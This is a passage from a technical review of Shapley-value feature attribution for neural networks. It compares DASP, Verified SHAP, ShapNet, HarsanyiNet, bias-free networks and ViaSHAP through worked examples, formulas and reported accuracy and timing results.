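| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.016–0.031 | 0.018–0.032 |

GradientSHAP was only slightly better than chance on all three datasets and almost indistinguishable from IG. A second score measures whether positive attributions lie inside the marked region and negative ones outside. Random attributions would score 0.5 on this measure, and GradientSHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.503.

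Larger networks did not reliably get better explanations. Across 90 comparisons covering all five attribution methods in the study, the largest network in a family scored significantly higher than the others in only 11. In 31, the differences were significant but a smaller network matched or beat the largest, and in the other 48 there was no significant difference. With GradientSHAP on the pet images, for example, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters scored 0.348 and one with 303 million scored 0.325. Most of the significant differences were small.

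An attribution can score low and still be faithful, because the network may rely on something outside the marked region. If a network recognized collapsed lungs by the tubes that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would highlight the tubes and score badly. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that their networks, which reached AUCs of up to 0.87 on the collapsed-lung images, may have used such cues.

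### Does a smaller Shapley error improve faithfulness?

These studies don't show that attributions closer to the exact Shapley values score better on faithfulness tests, because none of them varied the Shapley error while keeping the network, baseline and test the same. Lundberg and Lee's masking test comes closest to supporting this, but it used only 20 images and did not measure the error. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, the linear probe's attributions were exact Shapley values, yet their correlation with the size of the causal effects was 0.256, about the same as for DeepExplainer's approximations on the ReLU probe. The two probes differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that exact values don't guarantee a high score.

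A ranking based on exact Shapley values can also lose an ablation test to a much less accurate one. Take $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.4x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with zero as both the baseline and the replacement value. The first term is the saturated network from the discussion of DeepLIFT. The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$, and gradient × input gives $(0, 0, 0.4)$. The output starts at 1.4 and falls as follows:

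| Ranking | One feature replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Gradient × input does better than the Shapley values when the test replaces one feature, but worse when it replaces two. The test's first step removes one feature while all the others remain, whereas Shapley values also count a feature's effect when others are absent.

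## Can Shapley values be propagated through an ordinary network more accurately?

DeepSHAP makes errors because it gives each unit a single slope, regardless of which features are already present. Two later algorithms for trained networks instead track how a unit behaves over a group of coalitions (subsets of present features). Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which Ancona and colleagues introduced in 2019, passes the mean and variance of each unit's value through the network and returns an estimate of the Shapley value. Verified SHAP, which Boetius and colleagues published in 2026, passes guaranteed lower and upper limits through the network and returns an interval that must contain the exact Shapley value.

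### Averaging over coalitions of one size

In a random order of $n$ features, feature $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position. The number of features already present, $k$, is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to $n-1$, and the Shapley value is an average over these sizes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\big[v(S)\big]\Big).$$

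Each expectation runs over all coalitions of $k$ features that leave out $i$. Ancona and colleagues took this step from a 2008 method for weighted voting games. It leaves only $2n$ expectations per feature, but with 20 features, each expectation for $k = 9$ covers 92,378 coalitions. DASP approximates each expectation without listing the coalitions.

Start with the weighted sum that feeds a unit $j$ in the first layer. With a zero baseline, a present feature $l$ adds $w_{lj}x_l$ to this sum and an absent feature adds nothing. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean and variance of $w_{lj}x_l$ over the $m = n-1$ features other than $i$. If $k$ of these features are present at random, the unit's input has

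$$\text{mean } b_j + k\mu_j, \qquad \text{variance } k\,\sigma_j^2\,\frac{m-k}{m-1}.$$

The last factor accounts for the fact that no feature can be drawn twice. It brings the variance down to zero at $k = m$, where all the other features are present and nothing is left to chance. (The pseudo-code in the paper has $n$ in place of $m$ in this factor, so it leaves some variance even there.)

The mean and variance are exact. DASP then treats the sum as normally distributed, which is a good approximation when many features contribute similar amounts. Adding feature $i$ shifts the mean by $w_{ij}x_i$ and leaves the variance unchanged.

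### Passing means and variances through the layers

For the later layers, DASP uses a method that Gast and Roth (2018) developed in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* to track uncertainty in a network's predictions. The method replaces every value in the network with an independent normal distribution. At each layer, it computes the mean and variance of the output and treats that output as normally distributed.

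A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns means $\mu$ and variances $v$ into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad v' = W^2 v,$$

where $W^2$ squares each weight separately. For a ReLU whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has

$$\mu' = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

$$v' = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu'^2.$$

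Here $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and $\varphi$ is the variable's density. (Gast and Roth's paper has $\mu$ where the variance formula needs $\mu^2$.) The formula for the mean accounts for how often the unit is on across the coalitions, which a single slope does not.

Max pooling has a similar formula for the larger of two independent normal values $A$ and $B$. With $\theta = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$ and $\alpha = (\mu_A-\mu_B)/\theta$, the mean of the maximum is

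$$\mu_B + (\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\Phi(\alpha) + \theta\,\varphi(\alpha).$$

For a larger pool, the program combines the values two at a time, first across the rows and then down the columns.

For each feature and coalition size, DASP runs this calculation once with the feature and once without it. The difference between the two output means estimates the feature's average contribution to coalitions of that size.

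In Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a+b-1)$, there is only one coalition of each size once $a$ or $b$ is left out, so all the variances are zero and DASP gives the exact values, $(1.5, 0.5)$. To show how the approximation behaves, we can add a third feature with weight 1, which makes the network $\text{ReLU}(2a+b+c-1)$, and explain the input $(1,1,1)$.

When one other feature is present, the unit's input without feature $b$ is 1 if that other feature is $a$ and 0 if it is $c$, so the mean output is 0.5. Adding $b$ raises the input to 2 or 1 and the mean output to 1.5, so the true contribution of $b$ is 1. DASP replaces the two possible inputs without $b$ with a normal distribution of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Part of this distribution is below zero, and the ReLU sets those values to zero, which raises the estimated mean output to 0.542. With $b$, the estimate is 1.500, so the estimated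 contribution is 0.958.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| DASP, all sizes | 1.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.97 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 |

DASP is much closer to the exact values, but its attributions don't add up to the correct total. In the exact calculation, the averages at neighboring sizes cancel when added over all features. DASP's normal approximations differ slightly from feature to feature, so they leave a remainder. A large gap between DASP's total and the correct one shows that the approximation is poor, although a small gap doesn't prove that it is good. DeepSHAP offers no such check, because its total is right even when it divides that total wrongly among the features.

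### From $2^n$ evaluations to $n^2$

The method evaluates each of the $n$ features at $n$ coalition sizes, so the number of runs grows as $n^2$. The Parkinson's network from the accuracy comparison had 18 features, which makes 324 pairs of feature and size. Each pair takes two runs, and a run takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary evaluation because it propagates both means and variances. The total is about 1,300 ordinary evaluations, compared with 262,144 for the exact values.

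For an image with 784 pixels, the same count is about 2.5 million. Ancona and colleagues reduce it to the order of $Kn$ by using only $K$ evenly spaced sizes. With ten sizes, the image takes the equivalent of about 31,000 evaluations.

Skipping sizes works if a feature's contribution changes gradually as other features are added, but it fails for a unit that activates only when every feature is present. Suppose 100 features all change from 0 to 1 in the network $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_{100} - 99)$. Each has a Shapley value of 0.01, which comes entirely from the coalition of the other 99. If the ten chosen sizes include 99, every feature gets 0.1 and the total is 10 instead of 1; otherwise, every feature gets 0.

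### Where the normal approximation breaks down

DASP draws no random samples, so repeated runs give the same result and can't reveal its error. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues attribute DASP's bias to the assumption that units are independent. Units in the same layer receive the same features, so their values usually rise and fall together.

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) shows how large the error can be when hidden units are treated as independent. If $m$ hidden units all copy one input with variance 1, their average also has variance 1. Assuming independence gives a variance of $1/m$ instead, which approaches zero as the layer gets wider.

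Such an error can give credit to a feature that has no effect. Take two identical hidden units, $h_1 = h_2 = \text{ReLU}(z)$, and the output $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, which is always 0. Suppose that at some coalition size $z$ has mean 0 without a feature and mean 3 with it, with variance 1 in both cases. DASP doesn't account for the two units always being equal, so it treats $h_1 - h_2$ as random. It estimates a mean output of 0.33 without the feature and 0.56 with it, and so gives the feature a contribution of 0.23. The two errors would cancel if DASP's estimate of the variance of $h_1 - h_2$ were the same with and without the feature.

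The obvious remedy is to track the covariances between units. Earlier methods often left them out because no exact formula was available. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) use the same kind of propagation to look for small sets of features that keep a prediction stable. They write that the covariances after a ReLU "are thought to have no closed form solution". Kuang and Lin, however, derive exact formulas for ReLU and several other functions. On random networks with large input variances, their method typically reduced the error in the output distribution by a factor of tens to thousands compared with common approximations.

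Ancona and colleagues say that DASP can work with other ways of propagating distributions, so it could use these formulas. That would take more computation, since a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs.

Exact covariances would still leave the assumption that each value is normal. In another example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit fires only if this value exceeds 3, so it never fires. But a normal distribution with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3 percent of the time, and a large output weight can make the resulting error arbitrarily large. The first layer can have a similar problem if one feature has a much larger effect than the rest, because the sum then falls into two clusters, one with that feature and one without it.

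Two further limits are easier to remove. Ancona and colleagues describe DASP only for a zero baseline, but the formulas need only a small change for other baselines: the first layer starts from the baseline's weighted sum, and each feature contributes $w_{ij}(x_i - x'_i)$. Averaging over a background set would then estimate marginal Shapley values, as Chen and colleagues suggest, with computation proportional to the number of baselines. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* already includes baseline values in a related method, whose computation also grows with the square of the number of features. The second limit is that the original DASP paper gives rules only for linear layers, ReLU units and pooling, so other operations, such as attention, need their own rules.

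### Guaranteed bounds on a group of coalitions

Verified SHAP builds on neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output that hold for every input in a region. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, records the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2a+b-1$ lies between $-1$ and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2.

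To apply this to Shapley values, the algorithm divides the coalitions into branches. Each branch fixes some features as present and others as absent, and leaves the rest free. The algorithm lets each free feature take any value between its baseline and explained values. Limits that hold over this whole region also hold at its corners, where every feature takes one of those two values.

Let $\Delta_i(S) = v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$ be what feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. Suppose the algorithm has proved that $\Delta_i(S)$ lies between $\underline\Delta_B$ and $\overline\Delta_B$ for every coalition in branch $B$. If the branches together cover each coalition without $i$ exactly once, then

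$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\underline\Delta_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\,\overline\Delta_B.$$

The weight $\Lambda_B$ is the sum of the Shapley weights of all coalitions in the branch. The bound follows because the Shapley value is a weighted average of the contributions, so replacing each contribution with a lower or higher number lowers or raises the average.

A branch may contain billions of coalitions, but its weight has a short formula. If the branch fixes $s$ features, $r$ of them as present, then

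$$\Lambda_B = \frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!} = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Boetius and colleagues prove this with an integral, but putting the features in random order gives a shorter proof. The weight is the probability that the $r$ present features come before $i$ and the $s-r$ absent ones come after it. This probability depends only on the relative order of these $s+1$ features, and $r!\,(s-r)!$ of their $(s+1)!$ orders meet the condition. For example, a branch with one feature present and two absent has a weight of $1/12$, regardless of how many features are free.

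If the bounds are too wide, the algorithm splits a branch in two, with a free feature present in one half and absent in the other. It picks the branches that contribute most to the width of the bounds. Within a branch, it splits on the feature that could affect the contribution most, judging by bounds on the gradient.

In Example 1, start with feature $a$ and leave $b$ free:

1. With $a$ present, the ReLU's input lies between 1 and 2, and so does its output.
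2. With $a$ absent, the input lies between $-1$ and 0, so the output is 0.
3. The contribution of $a$ therefore lies between 1 and 2. The single branch has weight 1, so $1 \le \phi_a \le 2$.
4. Splitting on $b$ gives two branches of weight $1/2$. The contribution is 1 without $b$ and 2 with it, so $\phi_a = 1.5$.

For feature $b$, the output lies between 0 and 2 with $b$ present and between 0 and 1 with $b$ absent. Interval arithmetic therefore puts the contribution of $b$ between $-1$ and 2, although it is actually 0 or 1. The interval is too wide because its endpoints come from subtracting outputs that occur at different values of $a$. Splitting on $a$ gives the exact Shapley value, 0.5. DeepSHAP's attributions of 1.33 and 0.67 lie within the bounds computed before the split for both features, so only the split shows that they are wrong.

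### When the algorithm can stop early

Linear bound propagation reduces this waste by bounding each output with linear functions of the free features instead of numbers. For $f = 2a + b$, interval arithmetic gives an output between 2 and 3 with $a$ and between 0 and 1 without it, so the contribution of $a$ lies between 1 and 3. Linear bounds keep $b$ as a variable, which cancels in $(2+b) - b = 2$, so the lower and upper bounds are equal before any split. The same happens for every linear model, because a feature always adds the same amount.

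A branch that falls inside one linear region of a ReLU network also needs no further splits. In the earlier example, $\text{ReLU}(2a+b+c-1)$, the algorithm can find the Shapley value of $a$ by first splitting on $b$. If $b$ is present, adding $a$ raises the output from $c$ to $2+c$. The contribution is 2 for any $c$, so this branch needs no more splits. If $b$ is absent, adding $a$ raises the output from 0 to $1+c$. The contribution depends on $c$, so the algorithm has to split again. It needs three branches instead of four coalitions to find the exact value of $5/3$.

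The condition for stopping the algorithm is slightly stricter than the one Boetius and colleagues state, which is that the contribution is linear within each branch. The lower and upper bounds meet only if the contribution is constant. In the second branch, the contribution $1+c$ is linear, but its bounds are still 1 and 2.

The full algorithm divides all $2^n$ coalitions into branches only once and bounds the output $v(S)$ instead of the contributions, because a separate run for each feature would repeat much of the work. One set of branches then gives bounds for every feature, but the algorithm no longer finishes quickly on linear models, because adding any feature that has an effect changes the output. For $2a+b$, the first bounds are $-3$ and 3 for both features, and the algorithm has to try all four coalitions. It finishes early only on branches where the output is constant, for example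 because a ReLU is off across the whole branch.

In the worst case, the algorithm splits until each branch holds a single coalition, which amounts to full enumeration. It is then certain to finish, because the network's output for a single input can be computed exactly, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of features. The hardness results from the first section make it very unlikely that any exact method could avoid such growth for all networks.

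### How far Verified SHAP scales

Boetius and colleagues compared the algorithm with the SHAP library's exact method, which enumerates every coalition. They explained ten predictions for each of several tabular datasets, using 100 background samples, one GPU with 48 GB of memory and a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means that every exact value differs from the midpoint of its interval by at most 10 percent of the network's output.

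| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
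| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

Enumeration is faster than Verified SHAP for up to 20 features. On larger problems, Verified SHAP saves memory by discarding finished branches and keeping only a running total. Stopping early saves a lot of time on some datasets and almost none on others. On the credit-default data, for example, the bounds took 127 of the 133 seconds to come within 10 percent.

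The width of the first bounds predicts difficulty better than the number of features does. Across the tabular networks, this width had a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic scales, with the number of branches needed to come within 10 percent. A user can therefore tell early whether a long run is likely to succeed. The number of features is a poor guide, since the algorithm quickly found tight bounds for sonar, with 60 features, but could not find them for three datasets with 28, 56 and 58. One of the networks for those three datasets had only two hidden layers of four units each.

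Computation time also depends on the type of network. On the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 199 seconds for a network with residual connections and 670 seconds for one with tanh units. Bounds within 1 percent took 37 seconds for the tanh network, because the upper and lower bounds on a curved function narrow quickly at first but take much longer to become equal.

The choice of bounds involves a similar trade-off. Simple intervals often reached exact values sooner because they are quick to compute. But after 400 seconds on one sonar prediction, their margin was still 28.8 percent of the output on either side, compared with 1.1 percent for the combination of interval and linear bounds that Boetius and colleagues chose.

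The 34-second run on the handwritten digit in 64 patches was probably easier than a problem with $2^{64}$ distinct coalitions. The baseline was zero, so if the network codes black as zero, a black background patch is the same whether it is present or absent. The run took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits each, or at most $2^{21}$ splits in total. Full enumeration would need roughly that many if only 21 patches had any effect.

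### Choosing between an estimate and a guarantee

DASP's running time depends only on the number of features, the number of coalition sizes and the time it takes to run the network, so a user knows it in advance. DASP can handle hundreds of features, but it gives no bound on its error, and more computation stops helping once it has covered every coalition size. Verified SHAP's running time is hard to predict without a trial run, but its bounds are valid whenever the user stops it, and further splits can narrow them to any precision.

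For networks with up to about 20 features, enumeration is enough. Between roughly 20 and 60 features, verified bounds are worth trying first, since a short run often gives useful intervals. For an image explained pixel by pixel, the options are DASP and sampling. Sampling is slower but eventually becomes more accurate.

Bounds can also answer questions that don't require exact values. If the lower bound for one feature is above the upper bound for another, the first must have the larger Shapley value. If a feature's whole interval is above zero, the feature must have raised the prediction relative to the reference output. DASP's estimates can support either conclusion much sooner for a large network, but they can't prove it.

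## Can a network be built so that its Shapley values are cheap and exact?

A network can produce exact baseline Shapley values in one forward pass if its designer restricts how features interact before training it. DASP and the provable bounds of Boetius and colleagues instead start from a trained network and must handle whatever interactions it has learned. The restricted designs differ in which Harsanyi dividends can be nonzero. Additive models allow nonzero dividends for single features only, shallow Shapley Explanation Networks allow them for small groups, and HarsanyiNets allow them for a limited number of groups of any size.

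### Additive models

An additive model applies a separate function to each feature and sums the results:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i).$$

Each $g_i$ can be a small neural network, so a feature's effect can follow any curve. As with integrated gradients, each feature's baseline Shapley value is then simply its own effect,

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i).$$

For a background set, the mean of $g_i$ over the set replaces the second term. Wang and colleagues give the Shapley value as $g_i(x_i)$ alone, which is correct only if $g_i$ is zero at the baseline.

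Additive models can't represent interactions. In Example 2, where the function is $\min(a,b)$ and the input is $(3,1)$, feature $a$ contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. In an additive model, it would contribute the same amount in either order.

On some small tabular datasets, this hardly affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared an additive model with two ordinary networks. The additive model classified 59.7 percent of yeast proteins correctly, against 57.6 and 57.5 percent for the networks, and 96.9 percent of breast tumors, against 96.6 and 97.1 percent. Images are harder for additive models because the brightness of one pixel means little without the pixels around it.

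### Shapley Explanation Networks

Wang and colleagues' Shapley Explanation Network, or ShapNet, allows interactions within small groups of features. Each module usually takes two to four features and runs an ordinary small network on every combination of present and absent inputs. With four inputs, this requires 16 evaluations, from which the module computes exact Shapley values for its own function.

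A shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of its modules. Shapley values are additive, so summing a feature's Shapley values across the modules gives its exact Shapley value for the whole network.

The restriction is that no interaction can involve more features than one module reads. Take $\text{ReLU}(2a+b+c-1)$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the three-feature network from the discussion of DASP. Its dividends are:

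| Features | Dividend |
|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ or $c$ alone | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | $-1$ |

Two-input modules can match every entry except the last, because a sum of functions of two features has no three-way dividend. Three-input modules would work here, but the number of possible modules grows quickly with the number of inputs each one takes. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 16 billion groups of four.

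A deep ShapNet overcomes this limit by stacking layers. Each layer produces one value (or list of values) per feature, which the modules in the next layer take as input, with zero as the baseline. Wang and colleagues pair the features differently in each layer, following the pattern of the fast Fourier transform. With 16 features, four layers of two-input modules are enough for every feature to interact with every other.

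The final values add up to the prediction, so a deep ShapNet keeps the efficiency property. A feature that equals its baseline still gets zero. But the values are no longer exact Shapley values of the whole network.

For example, suppose the first layer computes Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a+b-1)$, at $(1,1)$, and passes on its Shapley values, $u = 1.5$ for $a$ and $w = 0.5$ for $b$. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(u+w-1)$, which is 0.5 with $u$ alone, 0 with $w$ alone and 1 with both, so it assigns 0.75 to $a$ and 0.25 to $b$. But if $b$ were absent from the input, the first layer would pass on 1 for $a$ instead of 1.5, and the second layer would output 0. Neither feature can raise the prediction alone, so the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. The second layer's values are wrong because it removes $b$'s value but keeps a value for $a$ that the first layer computed with $b$ present.

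On the yeast data, a deep ShapNet's own values had an average error per feature of 0.050, as a share of the total attribution, while KernelSHAP with 77 samples had an error of 0.015 on the same network. On the breast cancer data, the ShapNet had the lower error, at 0.017 compared with 0.037 for KernelSHAP.

Deep ShapNets also take about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. In a timing test, a deep ShapNet produced its values in less than half the time DeepSHAP needed to explain the same network. But DeepSHAP explained an ordinary network with the same number of parameters in less than half the time the ShapNet took.

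Their main advantage is that the Shapley values are available during training, so a penalty can act on them directly. On the breast cancer data, penalizing the absolute Shapley values raised their sparsity from 0.21 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed at 96.0 percent. Once a feature's value reaches zero in one layer, it stays at zero in all later layers, so the program can skip modules whose inputs are all zero.

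### From dividends to Shapley values

HarsanyiNet, an architecture from 2023, keeps exactness without limiting the size of an interaction. It relies on the equal sharing of dividends described earlier, an identity that John Harsanyi proved in 1963:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{H(S)}{|S|}.$$

The identity follows from the conditions that define the Shapley value. Any game is a sum of simple games, one for each group $S$, in which a coalition's value is $H(S)$ if it contains all of $S$ and zero otherwise. In each simple game, features outside $S$ add nothing, so they get zero. The members of $S$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares of $H(S)$. Adding up each feature's shares over all the simple games gives the formula.

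In the three-feature example, the Shapley value of $a$ is its own dividend of 1 plus half of each of its two pair dividends and a third of the three-way dividend, which is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac53$. The Shapley values of $b$ and $c$ are each $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

For an ordinary network, the identity doesn't save any computation, because finding all the dividends takes $2^n$ evaluations. HarsanyiNet avoids this by making each hidden unit correspond to one dividend.

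### Units that act as AND gates

Every hidden unit $u$ in a HarsanyiNet has a known set of input features, its receptive field $R_u$, and meets two requirements:

- Features outside $R_u$ have no effect on the unit.
- If any feature in $R_u$ is absent, the unit outputs zero.

The unit is therefore an AND gate over its receptive field $R_u$. Its value is $z_u(x)$ when all the features in $R_u$ are present and 0 otherwise, so its only nonzero dividend is that of the group $R_u$, which equals $z_u(x)$.

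The network enforces the requirements through its connections. Each unit has a set of children, which are input features in the first layer and units of earlier layers after that. The unit computes its value in three steps:

1. It takes a weighted sum of its children's values.
2. It replaces the sum with zero if any child is zero.
3. It applies a ReLU.

A unit's receptive field is the union of its children's receptive fields. When a feature is absent, the first-layer units that take it as input output zero, and so does every unit that depends on them.

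Training also has to choose the children. The choice of whether to connect two units is binary, so it has no useful gradient. The training algorithm therefore uses the binary choice in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. It also replaces the abrupt gate with a steep but smooth function. This function is still exactly zero if a child is zero, so the smoothing doesn't affect the second requirement.

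Direct connections from every layer to the output make the prediction a weighted sum of all the units, $f(x) = \sum_u w_u z_u(x)$. Dividends add up in the same way, and Harsanyi's identity becomes

$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in R_u} \frac{w_u\, z_u(x)}{|R_u|}.$$

The forward pass that makes the prediction has already computed every $z_u(x)$. Only divisions and additions remain, and these take little time.

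A HarsanyiNet with five units can reproduce all eight outputs of the three-feature example. Each unit averages its children's values, so at $(1,1,1)$ every unit equals 1.

| Unit | Children | Receptive field | Output weight | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | $a$ | $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $u_2$ | $a$, $b$ | $a$, $b$ | 1 | $1/2$ |
| $u_3$ | $a$, $c$ | $a$, $c$ | 1 | $1/2$ |
| $u_4$ | $b$, $c$ | $b$, $c$ | 1 | $1/2$ |
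| $u_5$ | $u_2$, $u_3$ | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $-1$ | $-1/3$ |

The prediction is $1+1+1+1-1 = 3$. If $c$ is absent, $u_3$, $u_4$ and $u_5$ switch off and the output falls to 2, the same as $\text{ReLU}(2+1-1)$. Adding up the shares gives $5/3$ for $a$ and $2/3$ each for $b$ and $c$, without running the network on any hybrid input.

The number of units limits the number of interactions. For tabular data, *HarsanyiNet* uses three layers of 100 units, so a network for 12 features can have at most 300 nonzero dividends out of 4,095. The paper argues that this is enough because most dividends were close to zero in several ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks. For handwritten digits, however, it measured only interactions among eight regions of each image.

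### Accuracy and error

The table shows the percentage of examples each architecture classified correctly, as reported in *HarsanyiNet*, and the root mean squared error of the deep ShapNet's Shapley values. The other two architectures had errors below $10^{-6}$ on every dataset, due only to rounding.

| Data | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet | Shapley error of deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
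| Census income | 84.57 | 84.14 | 84.72 | 0.412 |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91 | 57.17 | 59.70 | 0.127 |
| TV news commercials | 82.20 | 79.72 | 82.46 | 0.239 |
| MNIST digits | 99.16 | 40.18 | 93.85 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 89.34 | 20.48 | 73.51 | 0.409 |

All three architectures had similar accuracy on the tabular data. The shallow ShapNet failed on images, where small groups of pixels carry too little information. It classified 20.48 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while random guessing among the ten classes would get 10 percent.

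The comparison probably understates the accuracy of deep ShapNets. Its ShapNet figures come from running Wang and colleagues' published code ten times on each image dataset and keeping the best result. Wang and colleagues report 82.06 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.50 percent on MNIST. With those figures, HarsanyiNet's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from about 16 percentage points to 7, and the deep ShapNet is slightly ahead on MNIST, although the deep ShapNet's Shapley values would still not be exact.

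HarsanyiNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also well below 99.70 percent, the best result that Wang and colleagues list from 2021. Training it takes about twice as long as training an ordinary network of similar size (205 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 data, compared with 107).

The tabular datasets have at most 12 features, so enumerating every feature subset gives exact values without a special architecture. HarsanyiNet is more useful for images, or for a system that must explain every prediction immediately. DeepSHAP is a poor substitute on a trained HarsanyiNet because its errors there are large.

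### What the exact values refer to

HarsanyiNet's values are exact for one fixed baseline, which the paper sets to zero. The first layer's input is the difference between the sample and the baseline, so changing the baseline after training would change the network's predictions as well as their explanations. The one-pass formula therefore can't average over a background set to give marginal Shapley values. For example, a bank could not use it to compare an applicant first with all customers and then with approved customers only.

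For images, the HarsanyiNet's players are positions in a grid of intermediate values, not pixels. An ordinary convolutional layer, max pooling and a ReLU produce this grid from the image. Each position, with all of its channels, is one player, so a CIFAR-10 photograph with 1,024 pixels has only 256 players. A position is absent when all of its values are zero, which may not match the effect of blacking out or blurring any part of the photograph.

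The image errors in the table cover only the 12 foreground variables used for enumeration. For the full grid on CIFAR-10, the difference from Shapley sampling fell from 0.007 to 0.004 as the sampling run got longer, much as it did on MNIST.

On harder image tasks, the players are even further from the pixels. To classify 102 kinds of flowers, the HarsanyiNet started from a $14 \times 14$ grid of intermediate values in VGG-16, a pretrained image classifier. It reached 95.48 percent accuracy, compared with 97.9 percent for an ordinary network. On chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients and others, it reached 96.75 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for an ordinary network. But VGG-16 has already done much of the recognition by the time it produces this grid, and the Shapley values do not explain that part.

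### Networks without biases

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that removing the bias from every layer makes gradient × input equal integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline. IG, which is a different quantity from Shapley values, then takes one gradient to compute instead of the usual 20 to 300.

The proof uses the fact that weighted sums without biases, ReLUs and the usual pooling operations all scale with their inputs. Doubling every input doubles the output, and in general

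$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge 0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is the same as the gradient at $x$. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the explained input, and averaging it along that line changes nothing:

$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

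A network without biases need not be linear, because its gradient can differ between inputs that lie in different directions from zero. For example, the network for $\min(a,b)$ has no biases but has a kink where $a = b$. Gradient × input and IG give the same attributions for this network, but these differ from its Shapley values. Removing the biases makes IG faster to compute but does not bring it closer to the Shapley values.

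Hesse and colleagues developed these networks mainly for training with attribution priors. They call the loss of predictive accuracy from removing the biases "surprisingly minor" in two applications. The restriction may be easier to accept for images than for other data. Halving the brightness of a photograph halves every class score, so the predicted class stays the same. In a lending model, doubling every feature, including the applicant's age, would have to double the score.

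### Learning the values together with the prediction

ViaSHAP, which *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* introduced in 2025, places no restriction on the architecture. The network outputs one number $\phi_i(x)$ per feature and class, and the sum of these numbers is the prediction. Training minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty,

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}) - f(x') - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

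where the coalitions $S$ are drawn at random, with probabilities based on KernelSHAP's weights. The penalty is small if the numbers for the present features add up to the change in the network's output when only those features are present.

The paper includes a theorem that the numbers are exact Shapley values at the global optimum, but the proof assumes that the penalty reaches zero. This is possible only for an additive model, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network with interactions. If the penalty is zero for the coalition that contains only feature $i$, then $\phi_i(x)$ equals the change in output from adding $i$ to the baseline. That change depends only on $x_i$, so the prediction is a sum of one-feature functions. A network that computes $\min(a,b)$ can't reach zero penalty, because neither feature alone changes the output. Both numbers would have to be 0, but they must sum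 to 1.

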